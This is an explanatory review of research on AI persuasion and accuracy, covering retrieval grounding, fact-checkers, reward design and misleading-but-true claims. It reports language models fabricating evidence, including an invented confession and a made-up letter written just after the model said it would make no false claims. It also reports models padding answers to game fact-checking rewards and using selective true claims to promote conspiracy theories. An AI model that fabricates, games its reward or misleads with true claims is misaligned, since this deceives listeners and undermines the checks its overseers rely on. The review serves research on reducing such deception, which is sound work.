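Suppose a model is arguing that the UK should lift its two-child benefit cap. It turns the point it is making into a search query, such as how many children the cap affects. A search system returns the passages that match best, and the model writes its claims from them. A checker, usually another call to a language model, then compares each claim with its passage. If the passage doesn't support the claim, the system deletes the claim, corrects it or searches again.

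*Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot called PersuaBot that starts from a draft instead. In the paper's example, a model asking for donations to Save the Children makes up a story about the charity rescuing a girl named Maria from poverty. The system splits the draft into sections by purpose and checks each section's claims against pages from the charity's website, which don't mention Maria. It then searches for an inspiring story about a child the charity helped. It finds one about Maha, 10, and her sister Maya, 16, who were injured by a landmine in Yemen, and rewrites the reply around them. If the search finds nothing suitable, the system drops that part of the argument.

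Replacing a false claim with a true one should preserve more persuasion than deleting it. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 11 inaccurate claims per conversation. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, deleting those claims would reduce persuasion by 1.8 to 3.2 points, while replacing them with equally strong true claims would not reduce it.

### Which errors sources can prevent

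Grounding helps most when a model never learned a fact, learned an outdated version or can't recall it, but it can't help when no supporting evidence exists.

Retrieving sources also does little to counter a model's incentive to distort the facts. In the Old Bailey experiments, the models acting as prosecutors had the whole case file in their prompts, but training them to change beliefs still led them to invent a confession. A separate checker that compared each argument with the file could have caught it. When a model has an incentive to lie, supplying documents is not enough, and their use must also be enforced.

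Neither safeguard prevents one-sided selection, because a message can leave out every inconvenient fact and still match its sources. The sources may also be one-sided. PersuaBot's example reply says that Save the Children has saved over a billion children, a figure that passes the check because it comes from the charity's website.

### Conspiracy theories about recent events

A model knows nothing about events after its training, so it needs outside information to discuss them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested their "DebunkBot" in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They put facts from major news organizations into the model's prompt. Those facts were its only source on the event in the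 Trump experiment, but in the Kirk experiment it could also search the web, only to verify facts.

Participants who suspected a conspiracy talked with the model about it, read a list of 15 facts with citations, or chatted with the model about cats and dogs. The table shows how much more belief in the conspiracy fell in the first two groups than in the third.

| Event | Participants | Model's sources | Fall after the conversation (points) | Fall after the fact list (points) |
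|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump shooting | 472 | Supplied facts | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| Kirk assassination | 1,042 | Supplied facts and web search | 7.5 | 1.0 |

In the Kirk experiment, the list contained nearly the same facts as the model's prompt. Sourced facts alone changed belief very little, while a model that could apply them to each person's reasons changed it several times as much. Some of the difference may also come from general reasoning or from what the model found by searching.

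The model also changed its approach when it had few facts. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot Trump, and the prompt marked such questions as unresolved. The share of the model's sentences that used evidence and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and the share that stressed how much was still unknown was 7.2 points higher. So a persuader that lacks facts doesn't have to invent them, at least when uncertainty helps its side. This approach would be harder to use when promoting a conspiracy theory.

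Supplied facts didn't always override what the model had learned. In 34 conversations, around 3% of those in which it was supposed to discuss Kirk's death, the model denied that he had been murdered, although its prompt described the killing and it could look the event up.

Costello and colleagues don't report the accuracy of DebunkBot's claims, and they didn't test a version without the facts. Comparing their two experiments can't isolate the effect of web search either, because the event and the version of Google's Gemini model also differed.

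### Debunking from memory

Well-known conspiracy theories are different because a model has already learned the rebuttals. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used GPT-4 in one experiment and GPT-5.2 in another to argue against theories participants chose. They mention neither web search nor supplied documents, so the models apparently argued from memory. GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did, nearly twice the effect in the DebunkBot experiments. DebunkBot had much less evidence to work with, so this difference doesn't mean that sources made it less persuasive.

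The GPT-4 experiment, with 1,290 participants, also tested shorter replies. When the researchers told the model to be as brief as possible, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 18 claims instead of 26. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 at the usual length. After adjusting for initial belief, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points less persuasion to 6.9 points more. When the researchers instead told the model to avoid evidence and reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

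A grounded model might therefore remain almost as persuasive after a checker removed a third of its claims. But the brief model chose what to leave out and probably kept its best points, whereas a checker removes whatever it can't verify, which may include the most striking claims.

*Just the Facts* classifies the claims by type but does not rate their accuracy. In the GPT-4 experiment, 47% were specific empirical claims, such as one about how hot the steel in the World Trade Center became. A search could confirm or correct these claims most easily.

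### The same model with and without sources

The PersuaBot study comes closest to a head-to-head comparison. Furumai and colleagues had 160 people, 40 for each of four chatbots, role-play a conversation with a chatbot seeking donations and rate its persuasiveness from 1 to 5. They also ran simulated conversations about donating, visiting Japan and staying healthy, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The table leaves out a chatbot with hand-designed strategies, and its simulated results are averages across all tasks, user types and models.

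| System | Persuasiveness, real users | Supported claims, real users | Persuasiveness, simulated users | Supported claims, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.5 | 76% | 3.9 | 82% |
| Retrieval, removing unsupported claims | 3.1 | 89% | 3.2 | 88% |
| Retrieval, replacing unsupported claims (PersuaBot) | 3.9 | 94% | 3.9 | 95% |

PersuaBot was more accurate than the model alone and seemed no less persuasive. Its 0.4-point lead in persuasiveness with real users could be chance, and so could the other retrieval system's 0.4-point deficit. The 0.8-point gap between the two retrieval systems is less likely to be chance, and the simulated conversations show a similar gap. How a system handles an unsupported claim may therefore matter more for persuasion than whether it uses retrieval, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

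Removing unsupported claims didn't always improve accuracy. When Llama 3 recommended Japan to skeptical simulated users, 67% of its claims were supported under the system that removed unsupported claims, compared with 81% without retrieval. Furumai and colleagues suggest that a model still trying to persuade replaces the removed claims with new unsupported ones. This is a good reason to check the final reply as well as the draft.

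These results have serious limits. Persuasiveness ratings don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, and many people already accept the charity's case. The accuracy scores measured agreement with the websites PersuaBot drew on, which favors PersuaBot over a model that makes a true claim from another source.

A better experiment would randomly assign participants to four versions of one model, all given the British information prompt: one without documents, one with documents, one with documents and a checker that deletes unsupported claims, and one with documents and a checker that replaces them. The model would argue both sides of each issue, and all versions would take equally long to reply. Human fact-checkers would use sources independent of the system's. At the precision of the British fabrication test, detecting a one-point difference between any two versions would take about 14,600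 participants. The experiment would measure how much retrieval improves accuracy and test whether better evidence makes up for the persuasion lost when false claims are removed.

### Where search fails

In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers. In 18 of 120 searches, the relevant links on the search engines' first page offered only false information.

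*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) also reports that the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links, so access to search results evidently doesn't guarantee a better answer. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context. The test also measures whether a system spots a false premise, which is easier than getting dozens of claims right while arguing for one side, and it doesn't compare the same chatbot with and without search.

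Even a real citation may not support the claim beside it. Abu-Fadel cites a Washington University in St. Louis study, which found that the cited pages didn't support about 11% of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. At that rate, a persuader making 28 claims would attach a misleading citation to about three of them. Some of those claims may still be true, but a listener couldn't confirm them by following the link.

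A checker that compares claims only with their sources will also pass a falsehood when the source is false. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, but the story came from a video impersonating Le Point.

Search works better on claims that somebody has already fact-checked. In research by Morgan Wack and others, described by Abu-Fadel, models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may pick falsehoods that are easier to recognize, so their work may not explain the gap. But the gap suggests that search will help least with the obscure claims that the information prompt encourages. A published correction isn't always enough. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had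 written about them.

Breaking news is especially difficult because false reports can spread before reliable ones exist. The day after Kirk's death, the X account of Perplexity, an AI search company, posted that he was "still alive", as Gulfshore Business reported. DebunkBot's designers reduced this risk by having people compile the facts first. This approach is practical for one event but not for a chatbot that must discuss whatever a voter brings up.

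Search also doesn't make a persuader accurate on its own, as the pro-Trump chatbot's inaccurate opening messages showed.

### Delay and trust

Searching for sources and checking claims against them delays a model's replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to human speed and short replies, it became less persuasive. But the wait didn't drive people away, since those conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 at full speed. Voters might be less patient than these participants, who had agreed to take part in a study. A grounded model could still write long replies after a wait, so it needn't lose as much persuasiveness as the slowed AI did.

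An operator could avoid most of the delay by fetching documents on common topics in advance. It could also thoroughly check a single message and send that instead of holding a conversation. In the GPT-5.2 experiment in *Just the Facts*, one tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation (95% interval 58% to 101%).

Citations may make a persuader more convincing as well as more accurate. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites research in which people found a news chatbot more trustworthy and persuasive when it confidently presented claims backed by evidence. If citations have this effect even when they don't support the claim, a grounded model's remaining errors could do more harm than the same errors without citations.

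Many listeners won't check a chatbot's claims even when they can. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the chatbot more credible when it was more conversational. Some participants were offered a way to verify its answers. Nearly half of them clicked on it, and the offer reduced trust only among those who did. A persuader's operator therefore can't rely on listeners to catch a bad citation, and has to check that each source supports its claim before sending the message.

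## Rewarding persuasion and accuracy together

Checking claims before a listener sees them catches errors but doesn't change the model's incentive to make them. Developers can change that incentive by rewarding accuracy as well as persuasion during training.

### A weighted sum or a minimum standard

The simplest joint reward adds the two goals together. With E for persuasive effect in points and A for accuracy in percentage points, training maximizes

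E + *w*A

The weight *w* is how many points of persuasion the developer will give up for one percentage point of accuracy. At *w* = 0.2, a change that adds 10 percentage points of accuracy is worthwhile if it reduces persuasion by less than 2 points. Alternatively, the developer can use a constraint, setting a minimum accuracy *a* and maximizing E among the set-ups that meet it. The result is P(*a*), the largest persuasive effect available at that accuracy. A constraint is easier to choose sensibly than a weight, because most people could name an acceptable error rate but few could say how much persuasion they would give up for a percentage point of accuracy.

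A weighted sum can miss good compromises, as in this invented case:

| Set-up | Persuasive effect (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| K | 12 | 60% |
| L | 8.5 | 75% |
| M | 6 | 90% |

If these are the only set-ups, all three are on the Pareto frontier, because none beats another on both measures. L scores higher than K only if the weight is above 0.23, and higher than M only if it is below 0.17. No weight meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects L, but a constraint of 75% does.

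Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain geometrically why maximizing a weighted score can miss parts of the frontier. On a plot of the two goals, all outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximizing the score means moving that line outward until it last touches the frontier, so it cannot reach points where the frontier bends inward. If the whole frontier bends inward, only its two endpoints can maximize the score, as *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out.

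A developer who cares only about averages can get around the dent by sending half the listeners to K and half to M. This gives an average of 9 points at 75% accuracy, which is better than L. But half the listeners would talk to a persuader that is wrong 40% of the time. To give everyone an accurate conversation, the developer needs a standard that applies to each conversation.

Constraints are harder to optimize. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), a general comparison of such methods, notes that a constraint can reach any point on an inward-bending frontier but takes more computing power. A common technique uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the constrained goal that training can raise while the model violates the standard and lower once it complies. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) uses a multiplier to train models that work with images, maximizing correct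 answers while keeping a measure of hallucination risk within a set limit. At any moment, training is still optimizing a weighted sum, so on an inward-bending frontier the model may swing between the two ends without settling on a compromise.

An operator who chooses among drafts can apply an accuracy constraint without training, by discarding drafts that fail a fact-check and sending the most persuasive of the rest. Suppose about half of 12 drafts contain a false claim, and false claims don't affect how persuasive a draft is. Choosing among the remaining six or so would keep roughly three-quarters of the gain from choosing among all 12, if predicted effects follow a bell curve. For the British Llama models, which gained 2.32 points from this kind of selection, the constraint would reduce the gain by about half a point. The loss would be larger if the drafts tended to repeat the same error,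 since sometimes none would pass.

### A penalty for each dishonest tactic

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested a weighted sum on the model prosecutors that had learned to invent evidence. Wei and colleagues used this reward:

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1*f* − 0.3(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₁)

Here μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probability of guilt before the trial and after the prosecutor's three arguments, and *f* is a score for correct formatting. Each *x* stands for one of the 11 illegitimate tactics, such as inventing evidence, and equals 1 if a judge model finds that tactic anywhere in the trial and 0 otherwise.

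With this reward, inventing evidence increases the prosecutor's score only if it raises the juror's final probability of guilt by more than 0.3. Suppose an invented confession would bring the juror to 96%, about where the models ended up without the penalty. If honest evidence alone would have brought the juror to 80%, the confession adds 0.16 and loses 0.30 to the penalty, so the prosecutor scores higher without it. If honest evidence would have brought the juror to only 50%, the confession adds 0.46, which exceeds the penalty. Fabrication therefore still increases the score whenever honest evidence would leave the juror below 66%. These are the weaker cases, where a false conviction is most likely.

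The penalty also applies only once per trial to each kind of tactic, so after inventing one document, the model can invent five more without increasing the penalty. If the judge model catches only 80% of fabrications, the expected penalty drops from 0.30 to 0.24.

The right size for a penalty depends on the rest of the reward. When Liu and colleagues trained their small persuader, it earned 3 points for full agreement and lost 3 for rejection, and its strategy could add or subtract up to 2 more. Subtracting 0.3 for a lie would hardly matter on that scale.

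### What guidance and penalties achieved

Before using penalties, Wei and colleagues tried teaching the models which tactics were acceptable. They defined all the legitimate and illegitimate tactics in the prompt and forbade the illegitimate ones. This reduced forbidden tactics per trial by 6.2% for the smaller Qwen model and 13.8% for the larger one. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 trials in which a prosecutor had used no forbidden tactic. When the trials came from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%.

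These improvements faded once the researchers trained the models on belief change alone. The models fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat more honest than the others, but they too returned to forbidden tactics. Knowing the rules evidently did little to stop the models when breaking them earned a higher reward. In an 1849 assault case, a model that had the full list in its prompt noted while planning its last argument that it would make no false claims, then presented a letter dated November 1, 1849, that it had made up.

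Penalties had a larger and more lasting effect. The table shows the changes after 200 training steps with the penalized reward. All four models had the list of tactics in their prompts.

| Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuned first on GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Forbidden tactics per trial | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | no | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8 billion | no | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4 billion | yes | −72.1% | +31.0% |
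| 8 billion | yes | −60.5% | +48.5% |

All four penalized models became more persuasive and less dishonest during training, so there was room to improve on both. But their persuasiveness increased much less than that of models trained without the penalty. If the percentages apply to the original belief shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, the penalized models reached between about 0.47 and 0.64, compared with 0.86 without the penalty. Their gains would then be about a fifth to two-fifths of the gain without it.

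The reduction in forbidden tactics also overstates the improvement in accuracy. Seven of the 11 tactics are coercive, such as making threats or impersonating the court, and only four distort facts. Most of the reduction came from less use of the coercive tactics. A prosecutor can easily stop telling a juror that guilt "must" be above 90%, because the demand adds no evidence. Invented evidence is harder to give up because it can fill gaps in the honest case.

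The difference was large in the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, where the smaller model had earlier invented a confession. After fine-tuning and penalties, it relied on evidence in the file, including the constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed and the defendants' false statement that there was no other room. The juror's estimate of guilt rose from 10% to 35% after the model's first argument and to 82% after its second. The researchers picked this one trial as an illustration, but it shows that honest evidence could sometimes convince even a juror who initially thought guilt was unlikely.

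### Detecting fabrications without avoiding them

Some of the models' fabrications looked like honest mistakes, so Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognize them. During persuasion training, the models judged whether statements about a case were true. Extracted fabrications averaged about 10 words and real evidence about 33, so a model could have told them apart by length. To prevent this, the researchers added pieces of real evidence that were either reworded or had one detail changed.

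The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used nearly as many forbidden tactics as models without the extra training. Penalties reduced the use of these tactics but did little to improve detection.

Recognizing falsehoods evidently isn't enough when the reward favors using them. The result may partly reflect how the researchers taught detection, since answering a question about a finished claim is a different task from noticing a problem while writing. Combining the extra training with the penalty might work better than either alone, because the training would help the model recognize fabrications and the penalty would discourage it from using them.

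### Rewarding what the listener ends up believing

A developer can also penalize false beliefs in the listener instead of false statements by the persuader. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the house-viewing task that Wei and colleagues later used. The seller knew five facts about the house, such as whether it had a garage. After the conversation, another model estimated what the buyer believed about each fact. The paper's measure, belief misalignment, is how much further from the truth the buyer's beliefs had moved, divided by the number of messages the seller sent.

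The measure matched human judgments of deception better than counting falsehoods did. Its correlation with 20 people's ratings of 60 conversations was 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the share of the persuader's messages that contained false information.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house task in several ways:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
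|---|---|---|
| Before any instruction training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Meta's instruction-trained version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Rewarded for task success only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rewarded for task success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Rewarded for low misalignment only, same method | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Rewarded for low misalignment only, stronger method | 0.40 | 0.11 |

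The abstract highlights a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for Meta's version to 0.11 for the model in the last row of the table. The table labels that model as trained only to minimize deception, so the comparison is less useful for judging whether persuasion and accuracy can be rewarded together. Its task reward was also 0.13 lower than that of Meta's version, though the researchers call the difference insignificant because scores varied so much between conversations. The percentage is also hard to interpret. Before rescaling, the deception measure was negative when a seller left the buyer better informed, so a rescaled score of zero probably doesn't mean "no deception".

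The honesty goal alone can't explain the lower task reward, because training only for task success reduced it just as much. Something about the training itself seems to have made the model a worse seller. In the fairest comparison, among the three rows that used the same method, adding the honesty goal lowered misalignment from 0.44 to 0.29 while task reward stayed about the same. But the method couldn't raise task success even when that was its only goal, so it is a poor test of whether a model can become more honest with little loss of task success.

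Simply fine-tuning a model to imitate filtered conversations did better on the two goals together. It roughly halved misalignment compared with Meta's version and left the task reward unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning had a similar result in the British experiments, raising accuracy without a detectable change in persuasion.

Instructing models to be truthful did not work reliably. A much larger Llama model scored 0.75 for misalignment on the house task when told to be truthful, compared with 0.67 under its default prompt.

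### Fact-checking scores as a reward

The Old Bailey and house experiments worked because every case came with a list of true facts. A developer training a model to argue about taxes would instead need an automated fact-checker to supply the reward. Researchers have trained question-answering models this way, and their results show weaknesses in the fact-checker that a model trained to persuade could learn to exploit.

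Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a system called VeriScore, which extracts the claims in an answer and checks each against web search results. Their complete reward was:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ*b*

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term is close to the share of supported claims. The second term rewards detail. In the third, *b* is 1 if a judge model picks the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different versions of this reward.

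| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and a little for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, relevance and more for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

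The third row has the highest accuracy but the worst answers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer was that he was an immigration attorney, followed by many correct facts about immigration law.

The first term of the formula is F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim raises this term on average whenever the claim's probability of being true is higher than the term's current value. For example, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.71 on this term, and adding ten obvious truths would raise that to 0.81 without correcting any of the five errors.

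Other researchers ran into similar problems:

- *Baichuan-M3* (2026), on a medical model, describes how a penalty on the share of false claims can lead a model to add true statements of little value while keeping its main errors.
- *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for staying close to its source began copying the prompt word for word.
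- *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes detail and relevance in a similar reward because a model can otherwise score well with very short answers.

These methods reward another goal alongside accuracy. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, adding Chen and colleagues' relevance term reduced accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points and moved the model's answers from worse than the original model's to slightly better. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage of a checklist of verified facts and penalizes excessive length. *Baichuan-M3* applies the full penalty for false claims only once an answer does its main task well, so the model can't avoid the penalty by saying nothing useful.

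Some of this success may not be reproducible. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of training for accuracy, including the one by Chen and colleagues. On the same test, none substantially improved on the original Llama model. One method had the highest accuracy on biographies because its answers shrank to a single sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. The researchers used only a tenth of the original training steps for Chen and colleagues' method, so this failure doesn't refute the larger gains.

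The fact-checker, VeriScore, can also bias the reward. Amatya and colleagues labeled 300 claims by hand. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would penalize many supported claims, probably those with the least accessible evidence. A model trained to persuade with this reward would learn to prefer well-known facts, which listeners are more likely to have heard already.

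### A reward that padding can't raise

Adding persuasion to an accuracy reward should prevent some of this gaming, because a model that says almost nothing won't persuade anyone. Padding is a bigger risk. Messages with more claims tend to persuade better, so adding safe, true claims might raise both parts of the reward while the false claims remain.

A fixed penalty for each false claim would avoid that problem. If a claim adds *g* points of persuasion and has probability *p* of being true, and the penalty for a false claim is *c*, including it pays only if

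*g* > *c*(1 − *p*)

At the British estimate of 0.30 points per claim, a penalty of 1.5 points for each false claim would make a claim worthwhile only if it was more than 80% likely to be true. A penalty of 3 points would raise the threshold to 90%. Safe claims elsewhere in the message would not change either threshold.

If a made-up statistic added 2 points to the model's reward, a penalty of 1.5 would still leave a net gain. To rule out deliberate fabrication, the penalty would have to exceed the most that any false claim could gain. But a penalty that high would also make the model avoid true claims it was slightly unsure of, so a developer might reasonably penalize invented evidence much more heavily than ordinary mistakes.

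### How steep the measured frontier is

The Old Bailey results are the clearest measurement in this research of the tradeoff between persuasion and honesty, and the tradeoff looks steep. Penalties reduced the belief shift from 0.86 to between about 0.47 and 0.64 but did not eliminate dishonest tactics. However, these results estimate the loss for particular models and a particular reward, and the best honest persuader might lose less.

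Models that first learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples improved more in both persuasion and honesty than those that went straight to penalized training. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models that skipped the examples had explored too few effective honest arguments. The fine-tuned models reached tradeoffs similar to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, despite being much smaller. In a further test, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model also did best when trained with both examples and penalties.

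The source of the examples also mattered. Models trained on their own clean trials couldn't learn arguments they never made. They started out more honest but gained little from this once penalized training was under way.

The trials probably also exaggerate how much persuasiveness a model would lose by being honest with people. People might doubt an invented confession that the juror had been told to accept. And someone arguing about housing policy can look for more evidence, while the prosecutor had a fixed file. But listeners can seldom check a policy statistic during a conversation, so invented figures may work nearly as well on people as they did on the juror.

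Wei and colleagues found similar frontiers with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the juror. The results are therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of one listener, but two models may share weaknesses that people don't have. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 conversations between models, and the reviewers generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. Finding another listener's reaction plausible is much weaker evidence than being persuaded oneself. In all the joint-training experiments described here, the listener or the judge of quality was a model, so none measured how much an accuracy reward reduces persuasion among people.

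The judge is another weak point. In the Old Bailey experiments, the same Qwen model played the juror, counted the forbidden tactics and set the penalties. A prosecutor that learned to hide its dishonesty from that model would look honest in the results. The model counted only specific inventions, so it might also miss vaguer ones, such as an unnamed neighbor's suspicions. PhD students checked the judge's verdicts, but the penalized models they saw had been trained for only 100 steps, while the main results come from models trained for 200. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk of hidden dishonesty by using different models for training and final evaluation, though both stages checked claims against search results in the same basic way. A safer test would have human fact-checkers score the finished persuader with sources that weren't part of its reward.

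## True claims that mislead

Most remedies for inaccurate persuasion, such as accuracy instructions and fact-checking rewards, are meant to make each claim true. But true claims can still leave a listener with a false belief, and a persuader who isn't allowed to lie has a reason to look for such claims.

### Paltering

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a misleading impression. In one of their examples, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems. The car failed to start twice in the past year but started without trouble last week at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. The seller lies by answering "never" and palters by mentioning only last week's cold start. Lying by omission is more passive, because the seller says nothing while the buyer wrongly assumes that the car has a clean record.

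Suppose a chatbot arguing against a vaccine tells someone that the disease killed 100 people in their county last winter, that 60 of the dead were vaccinated, and that one of those 60 was a healthy 34-year-old woman. If all three claims are true, a claim-by-claim check would give the message a perfect score, but the listener will probably conclude that the vaccine does little good.

The chatbot left out that 950,000 of the county's million residents were vaccinated. The disease therefore killed about 6 of every 100,000 vaccinated people and 80 of every 100,000 unvaccinated people, so the unvaccinated were almost 13 times as likely to die. Adding the number vaccinated would reverse the impression without changing the message's accuracy score.

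People who are reluctant to lie will often palter instead. Rogers and colleagues had 550 people play the car's seller for a possible $1 bonus. Each chose between the truth, which had a 30% chance of a sale, and one misleading answer. For some, the misleading answer was a lie with an 80% chance of a sale, and 55% chose it. For the others, it was the true remark about the cold start, and 71% chose it even though its chance of a sale was only 60%. The researchers set these odds, so the experiment measures what sellers prefer, not how well paltering works. In the paper's negotiation experiments, people who paltered did about as well as people who lied.

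A reward that penalizes only false claims gives a model a similar incentive to mislead with true ones, because those don't lower its score. Penalizing distortion as well may not be enough, since the penalties in the Old Bailey experiments mostly reduced coercion.

### Accurate arguments for false theories

GPT-4o apparently used true claims to mislead people when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they rated only concrete claims that bear on the theory and found that 5.9% of those supporting the theories were false, or less than one per conversation. GPT-4o still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. The researchers suggest it did this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something untrue.

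The researchers distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. When the model was instructed to be accurate, the average accuracy rating was 85.6 for claims supporting the conspiracy theories and 89.9 for claims against them, a gap of 0.39 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a monitor that compared one conversation of each kind and flagged the less accurate one as promoting the conspiracy theory would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would have been right about 82% of the time when the model was free to lie. The instruction made the model less persuasive, but it also made its misleading conversations harder to detect by fact-checking.

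The researchers also looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy in each of the first three experiments. The table shows how far belief moved towards the theory when the model argued for it.

| GPT-4o's instructions and safeguards | All conversations (points) | Most accurate quarter (points) | Conversations in that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 10.7 | 132 |
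| Standard model, lying permitted | 11.9 | 11.5 | 97 |
| Standard model, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 5.1 | 94 |

In two of the three experiments, the most accurate conversations were nearly as persuasive as the average one, or more so. In the third, they had about four-fifths of the average effect. This is good evidence that promoting a conspiracy theory doesn't require frequent falsehoods.

The result for the most accurate quarter is weaker evidence that true claims alone persuaded people. Even that quarter may have included false claims, since the average claim for a theory scored only 65 in the first experiment. The researchers also didn't assign accuracy at random within each experiment, so the model may have been most accurate about theories with some truth to them. The automated check rated all but 9% of theories as false. If that 9% all fell into the most accurate quarter, they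 would make up about a third of it. The experiment with the accuracy instruction is more convincing because the instruction raised accuracy across the whole range of theories.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Accurate but misleading messages can do more damage than false ones if more people see them. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how each of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning, and then factored in how many people had seen each link.

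Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as misinformation. One unflagged link was to a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. The story was accurate, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous.

CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that, after weighting by views, unflagged vaccine-skeptical links lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged links. Flagged links had a larger effect per view, but far more people saw the unflagged ones, which explains almost all of the 46-fold gap. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of a story's effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk.

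These are estimates of vaccination intentions, not counts of people who went unvaccinated. Some unflagged links may also be inaccurate, because fact-checkers can't review everything. The total for flagged links may be small partly because flagging kept people from seeing them, which would be a success for fact-checking.

The per-view result partly supports the idea that falsehoods can be more persuasive than true claims. But the totals show that filtering out false claims achieves little if many misleading true ones get through. Even if an operator deleted every false claim a chatbot made, the chatbot could still tell each listener about the doctor who died. It could do so without intent to deceive, just as the Tribune could publish the story simply because it was news.

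### A prosecutor who reports every result

Economists have worked out exactly how far honest but selective evidence can move a listener who understands the selection. The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. By law, the prosecutor must report the full result of any investigation but can choose how to investigate, for example by deciding which forensic tests to run.

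If 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, a perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more by choosing an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this and calculates that an implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough to convict. The prosecutor therefore wins 60 convictions without misreporting anything, even though half of the people convicted are innocent.

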